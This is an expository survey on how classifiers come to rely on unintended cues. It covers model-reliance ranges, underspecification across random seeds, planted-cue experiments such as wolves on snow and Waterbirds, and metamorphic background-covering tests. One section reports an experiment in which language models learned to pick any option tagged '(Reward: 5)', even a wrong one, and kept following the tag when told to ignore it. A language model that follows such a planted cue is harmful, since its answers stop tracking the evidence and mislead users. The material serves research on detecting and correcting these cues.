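A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. In the cow-and-camel example with s and c at 0.9, the scrambled ground matches the animal half the time. The ground rule's errors therefore rise from 10% to 50%, so its reliance on the ground is 5. A third rule could follow shape and ground when they agree and choose between them with equal probability when they differ, and it would also score 90%.

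| Rule | Accuracy | Reliance on shape | Reliance on ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 90% | 5 | 1 |
| Follow the ground | 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Follow both, toss a coin if they differ | 90% | 3 | 3 |

Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in the set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model depends much on the feature. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model depends on it. When the range is wide, such as 1 to 5 here, good accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the feature. The ratio can't be computed when a model makes no errors, because its ordinary loss is zero. Subtracting the ordinary loss from the scrambled loss avoids this, and would give 0.5 for a perfect ground rule.

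Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, so they trained their own models to predict its violent-crime scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They counted a model as good if its loss was no more than about 10% above that of their reference model. Among the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So some good models ignored race and sex entirely, and scrambling these two features never raised a good model's loss by more than 56%.

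These ranges describe COMPAS itself only if at least one of the good models relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does. They also depend on how the analysts grouped the variables. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can partly stand in for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately, yet the analysis puts prior convictions and race in different groups of variables. Scrambling a variable is much easier in a table, where age has its own column, than in a photograph, where nobody has separated the animal from the ground. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for several kinds of simpler model, but left neural networks as an open problem.

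### Models that differ only in a random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on a same-source test. The same problem arises in a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 40%. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found that predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D they started the fitting from.

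They then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training each network several times and changing only small details, usually the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and other random choices. They compared the resulting models on an ordinary test and on stress tests, which use specially chosen or altered inputs.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, where their accuracies were nearly identical, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the images on average. They disagreed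 on 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

Accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 19.7%, a fall of about 56 points, and the spread between copies was small by comparison. Underspecification explains why some copies did better than others, but most of the fall was common to all fifty, so choosing the best copy would not have solved the problem.

The experiments with language models come closer to showing which features the models used. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times, and then trained each version 20 times on each of two tasks. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. The researchers checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They correlated the results with the real share of women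 in each profession. A correlation near zero would suggest that a model made little use of gender stereotypes. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test. In the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital records with 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The versions scored within about two points of each other on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more widely. The risk estimates from two versions that differed only in their seed changed by very different amounts. In a preliminary check, a version trained without the time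 of day did equally well on the ordinary test, so the model could reach the same accuracy without that cue.

When several models tie on the ordinary test, developers can use a further requirement to choose between them without giving up accuracy. But they need to know which requirement to impose, and D'Amour and colleagues found that doing well on one stress test was often a poor predictor of doing well on another.

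### Agreement between models

If equally accurate models can use different features, is a prediction more trustworthy when several models base it on the same ones? *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models agree in this way. It compared five kinds of model on 24 datasets, each a table of facts about people or things with a category to predict. Four of the models were built from decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no questions. The fifth, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for the best tree model.

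Thackshanaramana kept only the test items to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of them. For each item, the study used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each input contributed to each model's prediction. It then compared the models in pairs, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two models rank the inputs in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, even though the two models gave the same label. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

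Tree models and logistic regression can rely on different features partly because they can represent different relationships. If income depends on the combination of education and experience, a tree model can learn that combination, but a plain logistic regression can only give each input its own weight. In a sample of 200 people from the study's census data, both models predicted the same income group for each person. The tree model, XGBoost, relied mostly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on years of education, sex and age.

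Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement, and regards a smaller experiment as the best evidence. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds ranked the inputs in the same order, while the rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.37. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, which the main study used. If the smaller experiment used them too, changing the seed would have produced the same model. Neural networks also fit the argument less well, since 34.4% of the comparisons between two neural networks had a correlation below 0.5.

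The study also proposes a score for a single prediction. For an item x and k models that give it the same label, R(x) is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

R(x) = (sum of the correlations for all pairs) / (number of pairs), where the number of pairs is k(k − 1)/2

If the correlations between three models are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, R(x) is 0.6. Thackshanaramana treats scores above 0.7 as stable and scores below 0.5 as a warning. To test the score, the study calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them about the inputs. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases when R(x) was above 0.7 and 34.1% when it was below 0.5.

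That is a large difference, but Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the cut-offs came from the same datasets as the test and that the score is a rule of thumb with no statistical guarantee. The fifth model was also not very independent of the rest. Four of the five models used decision trees, so six of the ten pairs compared two tree models.

More basically, R(x) measures whether models agree with each other, not whether they use the intended features. If five models all label a cow by the grass and the attribution method reports this correctly, R(x) is 1. A sixth model trained on the same photographs would probably use the grass too, and its agreement would count as a success for the score. Similarly, Clever Hans answered many different questioners correctly because they all moved their heads at the right moment. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because one model may recognise a cow by its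 head and another by its legs, and both are intended features.

Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that what a model relies on doesn't depend on chance details of its training or on its type. It is evidence that the models use the intended features only if they would have been unlikely to learn the same unintended cue. Research on how neural networks learn suggests that models are often likely to share such a cue.

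### Why training may prefer the cue

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and many regard it as a reason networks work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that this bias can also lead networks to ignore useful features. They used white swans and bears as an example. A single cut on colour separates most of the pictures but fails on polar bears. Shape works almost perfectly but requires a more complicated rule. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows.

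In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made images by joining two small pictures. Images in the first class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and those in the second paired a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half at a time. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the digits but didn't change when they scrambled the vehicles.

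The preference for simple features persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In an artificial dataset, the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each of the others could give 100%, but the networks still relied only on the simplest one. Combining several networks, a common way to improve predictions, could also fail to help. D'Amour and colleagues' language models varied in how much they used gender, but the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments all relied on the same simple feature. Agreement between models is therefore limited evidence that they have learned a reliable feature, because separately trained models are most likely to share a cue that is easy to learn and almost always right.

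Later theory describes when the cue has the advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of neural networks, that the cue is learned faster early in training if:

(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the intended feature)

Here α is the share of training items in which the cue matches the label, and strength is roughly how prominent a feature is in the input. If α is 0.9, the condition holds only when the cue is more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature. If α is 0.5, the condition cannot hold because the cue carries no information about the label. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) adds that a network can effectively lose other features if simple ones are enough to classify the training set perfectly.

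The training method also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two procedures for adjusting a network's weights, using images of digits with an added pixel as a cue. Standard stochastic gradient descent favoured whichever feature was more prominent, while the newer Muon learned both at about the same rate. The standard method did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. So a preference for simple or prominent features is harmful only when the cue is the simple or prominent feature.

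*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to record its mistakes. More data can push a network from a simple cue to a complex feature, but only if the better predictions save more bits than the longer rule adds. Suppose the ground rule takes 100 bits to write down and is right 90% of the time, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Correcting mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per photograph with the ground rule and 0.08 with the shape rule, so the shape rule needs fewer bits in total after about 2,300 photographs. If both rules are equally accurate, the longer one always needs more bits in total, however much data the developer collects.

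It is less certain how far this account applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general rigorous definition, so researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. Even on that data, the bias may be less extreme than it first appeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the leading components of networks trained on the digits and vehicles, and reports that the networks generally pick up the vehicle half. The two findings may be compatible, because a network can hold information about the vehicle while using only the digit to choose a label.

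## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Researchers can directly measure how far a classifier relies on a cue by planting the cue themselves. They add a cue, such as a background or a written tag, that goes with the label in the training data, and train the classifier. Then they test it on items where they have removed the cue or moved it to the wrong class. Because they know where the cue is, they can count how often the classifier's label follows it.

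### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the most famous example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. It was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

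The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Each student looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that most influenced the label, and answered the questions again.

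| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of the students had trusted the classifier even though they could see both of its mistakes. The explanations probably account for most of the change, but some students may have thought harder the second time, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

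Ribeiro and colleagues also devised a test for individual predictions. They trained classifiers to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, then picked a quarter of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy only if it stayed the same when they removed those features from the review. They used the test to evaluate explanation methods, but it is also close to a direct check of whether a prediction is reliable.

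The check can miss a classifier's reliance on a planted word. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and a planted word that goes with positive reviews, and either is enough for the label "positive". Removing the planted word doesn't change the label, so the prediction passes, although it may have rested partly on that word. The check also requires a list of untrustworthy features, which a developer seldom has.

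In another experiment, they planted ten artificial features in the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They trained pairs of classifiers until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy could not distinguish the two classifiers in such a pair. The experiment does not show how common these pairs are, because they were deliberately searched for.

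### Waterbirds and the worst-served group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a larger test of the same kind, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water or forest. The classifier has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

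The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which gives enough examples to measure every group. Sagawa and colleagues computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so the average is what a test from the same source as the training data would have given. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

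They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in several ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss to minimise = the largest of the four groups' average losses

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
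| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, default settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With the strong penalty, the two kinds of training differ by less than one point in average accuracy but by 63 points in worst-group accuracy. The average differs so little because the two groups in which bird and background disagree make up only 5% of its weight. Group DRO needed the penalty or early stopping because a large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 rare ones, which leaves little loss to reduce in any group.

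Worst-group accuracy reveals reliance only on the cues used to define the groups, and each group's figure is itself an average. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), researchers changed the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds. Most of the existing correction methods they compared had notably lower worst-group accuracy on the new mix.

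### A tag on the right answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) planted a cue in training data for language models while keeping every label correct. They further trained Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a collection about everyday knowledge. They tagged the right option "(Reward: 5)" and every other option "(Reward: 0)", to represent the quality scores and ratings that such training data can include. A model could therefore get every training label right either by answering the question or by copying the letter of the option tagged "(Reward: 5)".

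They then tested the models on 300 new questions, either with no tags or with "(Reward: 5)" on a randomly chosen wrong option.

| | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the tagged wrong option | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chose it after training without tags | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Accuracy with no tags, averaged over four versions of the tag | 78% | 78% | 72% |

The four versions used the words "Reward", "Score", "Temperature" and the nonsense word "Florp". In all four, the models chose the tagged wrong option on 97 to 100% of questions, so they depended on the tag even when its word had nothing to do with reward.

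A test without tags would have almost completely missed the models' reliance on them. The models' accuracy on untagged questions was only 1.7 to 8.3 points below that of models trained without tags. Removing a cue shows whether a model needs it, but a model that doesn't need a cue may still follow it. Hans could not do arithmetic, so removing his cue was enough to expose his reliance on it. Jia and Wu's models could answer most of the questions without the tag, but they still followed it when it was present.

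Jia and Wu compared which option each model scored highest on the same 294 questions with and without tags. On 79% of the questions for Qwen3 and 81% for Gemma, the model scored the right option highest when there were no tags and a wrong option highest when that option was tagged. The same model can therefore answer a question reliably without a tag but unreliably with one, even when the tag happens to be on the right option.

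Jia and Wu also varied how often the tag was right during training, while keeping every label correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they trained Qwen3 three times at each of two settings and tested it on 500 questions:

| How often the tag was right in training | Accuracy with no tags | Chose the tagged wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 94.6% |

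Results differed on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that Jia and Wu turned into multiple-choice questions. Models trained with a tag that was always right again followed it almost always. But without tags, their accuracy was only 32 to 41%, compared with 81 to 87% for models trained with a tag that was right half the time. Testing without tags would therefore have exposed the problem here. Jia and Wu do not explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different tag formats and training settings.

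Telling the models to ignore the tags hardly helped. Qwen3 chose the tagged wrong option on 291 of 300 questions with the instruction and 296 without it, and Gemma chose it on all 300 with the instruction. With the same instruction, models trained without tags answered 78% and 86% of the questions correctly. Jia and Wu tried only one wording at this stage, so another might work better. They also put an instruction to ignore the tags into every training example, and the models still followed the tag more than 99% of the time. That is less surprising, because the tag still marked the correct option in every training example.

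The models also came to depend on the tag when few training questions had one. With about 61 of 6,000 training questions tagged, Gemma's accuracy was 48% and Qwen3's 50% when the tag was on a wrong option, compared with 82% and 67% for models not trained on tagged questions. With 10% of training questions tagged, accuracy fell to 8% and 10%. Accuracy on untagged questions stayed above 81% in all the mixtures. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the models not trained on tagged questions were tested on more questions, so small differences mean little.

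As a control, Jia and Wu trained a version of Qwen3 only on general instructions, with no tagged questions. It still chose the tagged wrong option 59.7% of the time, which makes the main result harder to interpret. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) similarly reports that most of the language models it covers already followed cues in plain text before they had any training as assistants. Training on untagged questions may therefore suppress an existing tendency, and training on tagged questions may restore and strengthen it. The experiment shows that tagged data lead to far more cue-following than untagged data, but not that the tags created the tendency.

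### Correcting a model that relies on a cue

Planted cues also let researchers check whether a correction works. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on nine image datasets. In eight of them, they controlled the link between a cue and the label. One such cue was the boldness of a watermark on pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces. They kept the data scarce, as it often is in medicine. In those eight datasets, each group in which the cue and the label disagreed had only eight training images and two validation images.

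| Method | What it does | What it must be told | Datasets on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss | The cue's value in every training and validation image | 0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers from each group | The cue's value in enough images to balance the groups | 1 |
| P-ClArC | Finds the pattern of internal activity that represents the cue and removes it | The cue's value in a sample of images | 0 |
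| RR-ClArC | Finds the same pattern and penalises the network for responding to it | The cue's value in a sample of images | 2 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images in which the cue has changed but the true class has not | A teacher's judgement of each altered image | 6 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, alters each image just enough to change the classifier's label. A teacher, who could be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has become bolder, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. On a simple dataset of coloured squares, CFKD raised the average of the four groups' accuracies from 51.1% to 94.5%, while group DRO reached 61.3% and deep feature reweighting 52.1%. But on one set of tissue images, CFKD did not improve this average, and worst-group accuracy fell from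 42.1% to 36.2%.

There are reasons to discount CFKD's lead somewhat. Bender helped devise the method. Its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and a developer with only the biased data would have no such teacher. Deep feature reweighting normally uses images held out from training, but Delzer and Bender reused the training images so that all the methods had the same data. The network already labelled most of those images correctly, which left little for the method to correct.

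The other four methods need someone to know and record the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this by grouping images according to which parts had influenced the classifier, but they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In one of these, the procedure grouped faces by background colour, although the planted cue was gender. The best settings were also hard to choose, because a setting could look good by getting two validation images right by chance. In practice, all five methods depend on someone who already knows the unintended cue or can recognise the intended features without it.

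A correction may also work only when the cue is in the same position as in training. Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it on two models, with the hint always before the question in training. When the hint was also there at test time, each version removed at least 80% of the models' switches from the right answer to the hint's wrong one. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the versions removed only 14 to 28% of these switches.

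Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which Gupta and colleagues consider a shortcoming. They are right if the person giving the hint is likely to know the answer. But a reliable answer should not depend on a hint that carries no evidence, even if the hint is correct.

### Planted cues and natural data

These experiments show that a classifier can rely on an unintended cue while its accuracy stays high. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens with unaltered data, because the experimenters chose both the cue and its strength. The background matched the bird in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, and the tag was always right in Jia and Wu's main experiment. Jia and Wu did not measure how common such tags are in real training data.

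Later accounts sometimes overlook this limit. Delzer and Bender write that such correlations are common in popular datasets and give the wolf in the snow as an example, but Ribeiro and colleagues had picked the 20 photographs to produce that result.

The same article by Ribeiro and colleagues contains a better example of a natural cue. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a widely used collection of newsgroup posts. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-back messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages and rose to 69.0% on the web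 pages. This is one dataset, and estimating how often natural data have this effect would require checking many datasets that researchers had not chosen for their faults.

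## Covering the object or its background

Researchers who plant a cue know where it is, but a test set of ordinary photographs records only the correct labels, not which features a network should use or does use. Software testers have long had a similar problem. One of their solutions, which also works for classifiers, is to change the input in a known way and check whether the output responds as it should. With a photograph, a tester can hide the object, hide everything else, or put the object somewhere new.

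### Checking outputs against each other

T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed this approach, metamorphic testing, in 1998. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, explain it with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.5, but she knows that this equation holds for every x:

sin(π + x) = −sin(x)

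She runs the program on 0.5 and then on π + 0.5 (about 3.642). If it returns 0.479 and −0.479, it passes. If it returns 0.479 and −0.451, it contains an error, but she can't yet tell which output is wrong. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a program that returned zero for every input would satisfy the equation, and so would one that returned twice the right value. The rule also needs to be justified. The rule for sines can be proved, but a rule for photographs depends on someone's judgement about what should determine the label.

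### Two relations for photographs

Tian and colleagues wrote two such rules for image classifiers:

- **Object-covered relation:** if the tester hides the object and leaves the background alone, the label should change, or the model should become less certain of it.
- **Object-only relation:** if the tester hides the background and leaves the object alone, the label should stay the same.

They applied both only to correct predictions, because when a prediction is wrong, the image may not contain the predicted object. They located the object using annotations that came with the images. ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, has bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people have drawn around the objects. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually have several labels each, has outlines of the objects.

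Tian and colleagues made six altered pictures from each image by filling the object and the background separately with black, grey and white. They counted a relation as broken only if it failed in at least two of its three pictures, and they called a prediction unreliable if it broke a relation. They chose plain colours because a patterned or realistic fill would add features of its own. They also tried software that paints in a plausible background, but it left part of a pitcher visible and took about 15 seconds per image.

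The object-covered relation needs a measure of certainty. For a label l with probability p(l), it is the smallest gap between that probability and any other label's:

C = min |p(l) − p(j)|, over all labels j other than l

When l is the model's top label, C is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a computer mouse beside a keyboard, and gives these results:

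| Picture | Label | Highest probability | Second highest | Certainty | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | mouse | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 | |
| Mouse covered in black | mouse | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Kept |
| Mouse covered in grey | mouse | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Kept |
| Mouse covered in white | mouse | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.74 | Broken |
| Background covered in black | mouse | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Kept |
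| Background covered in grey | soap dispenser | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Broken |
| Background covered in white | soap dispenser | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Broken |

The prediction fails the object-only relation, breaking it in two of three pictures. It passes the object-covered relation, although the model answered "mouse" for all three pictures in which the mouse was hidden. Its certainty fell in two of them, which indicates that the mouse had contributed something to the prediction, and the relation requires only that. With the white fill, the probability of "mouse" fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, but certainty rose because it also depends on the second-highest probability, which fell further.

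COCO images need a different measure because their labels aren't mutually exclusive. Tian and colleagues calculated the certainty of each label as |2p − 1|, where p is its predicted probability, so a probability of 0.8 gives a certainty of 0.6. If the model predicts the same set of labels after the researchers cover the objects, its certainty about every label must fall. An image with three labels therefore breaks the relation if the model's certainty about even one of them stays the same.

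### Results for 21 models

Tian and colleagues tested 18 ready-made ImageNet models on 50,000 images and three COCO models on 40,504 images. The table shows five of these 21 models. The percentages in the last three columns are shares of each model's correct predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Broke object-covered relation | Broke object-only relation | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 70.3% | 0.63% | 18.83% | 0.55% |
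| ResNet101 (ImageNet) | 76.4% | 0.90% | 12.93% | 0.70% |
| NASNetLarge (ImageNet) | 82.7% | 2.00% | 8.79% | 0.93% |
| ResNet50 (COCO) | 34.5% | 4.71% | 34.91% | 3.0% |
| TResNet-XL (COCO) | 47.9% | 4.93% | 24.38% | 1.9% |

Across the ImageNet models, 0.63% to 2.00% of correct predictions broke the object-covered relation and 8.79% to 18.83% broke the object-only relation. The article's text gives 9.79% as the low end of the second range, but its table lists 3,634 violations for NASNetLarge, which is 8.79% of that model's correct predictions. The COCO rates are higher, at 4.71% to 5.49% and 24.38% to 34.91% respectively. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since a change to any one of several labels breaks the object-only relation.

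Different models broke the relations on different images. Of the ImageNet images on which at least one model broke the object-only relation, 31.8% were images on which only one model broke it, and fewer than 2.7% were images on which all 18 did. Tian and colleagues conclude that the failures are more likely due to the models than to the images. The differences between models fit the earlier finding that equally accurate models can use different features, but they would also appear if the fills disturbed each model somewhat at random.

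Predictions about small objects violated the relations more often, and Tian and colleagues advise extra care when the object fills less than 30% of the picture. They suspect that models rely on the background when the object is small. But the object's size also determines how much of the picture the test covers. If a ball fills 2% of a photograph, the object-only version is 98% flat colour.

Among the 18 ImageNet models, accuracy correlated at −0.901 with the share of predictions that broke the object-only relation and at 0.702 with the share that broke the object-covered relation. On the fitted lines, ten more points of accuracy went with about 7.9 points fewer violations of the object-only relation and 0.8 points more of the object-covered relation. More accurate models were much better at naming an object without its surroundings, but slightly more likely to name a hidden object with no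 drop in certainty. When Tian and colleagues trained two kinds of network from scratch, three times each, violations of the object-only relation fell steeply early in training and then levelled off as accuracy did.

### What a broken relation is evidence of

Neither relation can establish that a prediction rests mainly on the background, although Tian and colleagues treat a broken relation as a sign that it does. Suppose a network gives a label whenever its evidence adds up to more than 10 points. If the object supplies 8 points and the background 4, the network gives the correct label but loses it when the background is removed. The prediction breaks the object-only relation, although two-thirds of the evidence came from the object. If the object supplies 11 points and the background 15, the network keeps the label when either is removed, but with less certainty each time. That prediction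 satisfies both relations, although most of the evidence came from the background.

Two graduate students checked samples of the study's flagged predictions from three ImageNet models. They counted an object-covered violation as genuine if the fill had really hidden the object, and an object-only violation as genuine if the fill had really left the object in view. By this standard, 64.1% of the object-covered violations and 96.4% of the object-only violations were genuine. Most of the failures were photographs of several objects, such as a display of sweets, in which the box marked only one. These precision figures show that the alterations usually worked as planned, but the students could not see what the model had used. The figures do give a reason to lower the object-covered rates. For NASNetLarge, 65.0% of the sampled violations were genuine, which would reduce its rate from 2.00% to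 about 1.3%.

The fill can also change the label by itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, warn that blacking out pixels can bias a test, because the black area is still part of the network's input. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they removed parts of a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever parts they removed, a ResNet-50 network gave a wrong label such as "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of missing squares. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, kept its original label or gave a reasonable one.

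A small change anywhere in a picture can alter the label. Torikoshi, Nishi and Takahashi (2023), in *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI*, took 999 photographs that the network VGG16 labelled correctly and altered a randomly placed square of 10 by 10 pixels, for example by blurring it or blacking it out. The network gave a wrong label in 5.48% of about 2.5 million tests. In Tian and colleagues' study, 15.14% of correct predictions by the same kind of network broke the object-only relation. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't meaningfully be subtracted, but they suggest that some violations reflect only the network's sensitivity to small changes.

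Tian and colleagues repeated the test on VGG16 with 15 colours to check whether three were enough. The two versions agreed on most predictions, but the share that broke the object-only relation rose from 15.1% to 18.6%, and 63 of the 232 predictions that had broken the object-covered relation with three colours no longer did. All 15 fills were flat colours, so the comparison could not reveal a bias common to flat colours.

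They did not measure how many background-based predictions the method misses, which would require knowing what the passing predictions were based on. The method misses some because it treats everything inside the marked box as the object. A classifier that recognised cows by a yellow ear tag, for example, would easily pass both relations. The test also needs a person, or another program that makes its own errors, to locate the object first.

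Tian and colleagues also report that unreliable predictions distort measured accuracy. For this analysis, they applied the relations to wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Setting aside the images that broke the object-only relation raised the ImageNet models' accuracy by 8.84 points on average. NASNetLarge, for instance, scored 88.40% on the remaining images and 49.44% on those set aside. Tian and colleagues advise developers to exclude such images when comparing models. But the gain may just reflect an easier test. Images with small or half-hidden objects are hard, and a model is more likely both to mislabel a hard image and to change its label when the image is altered. Excluding images that break the relation would also leave each model with a different test set, which makes comparison less fair.

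### Moving the object to a new background

Swapping backgrounds avoids some of these problems, because the altered picture still contains a real scene. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture in its own category, or from a picture in a randomly chosen category. Unlike a test with flat fills, this comparison controls for rough edges and other traces of the pasting. Both versions have them, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from the information the background gives about the category.

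| Pictures | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

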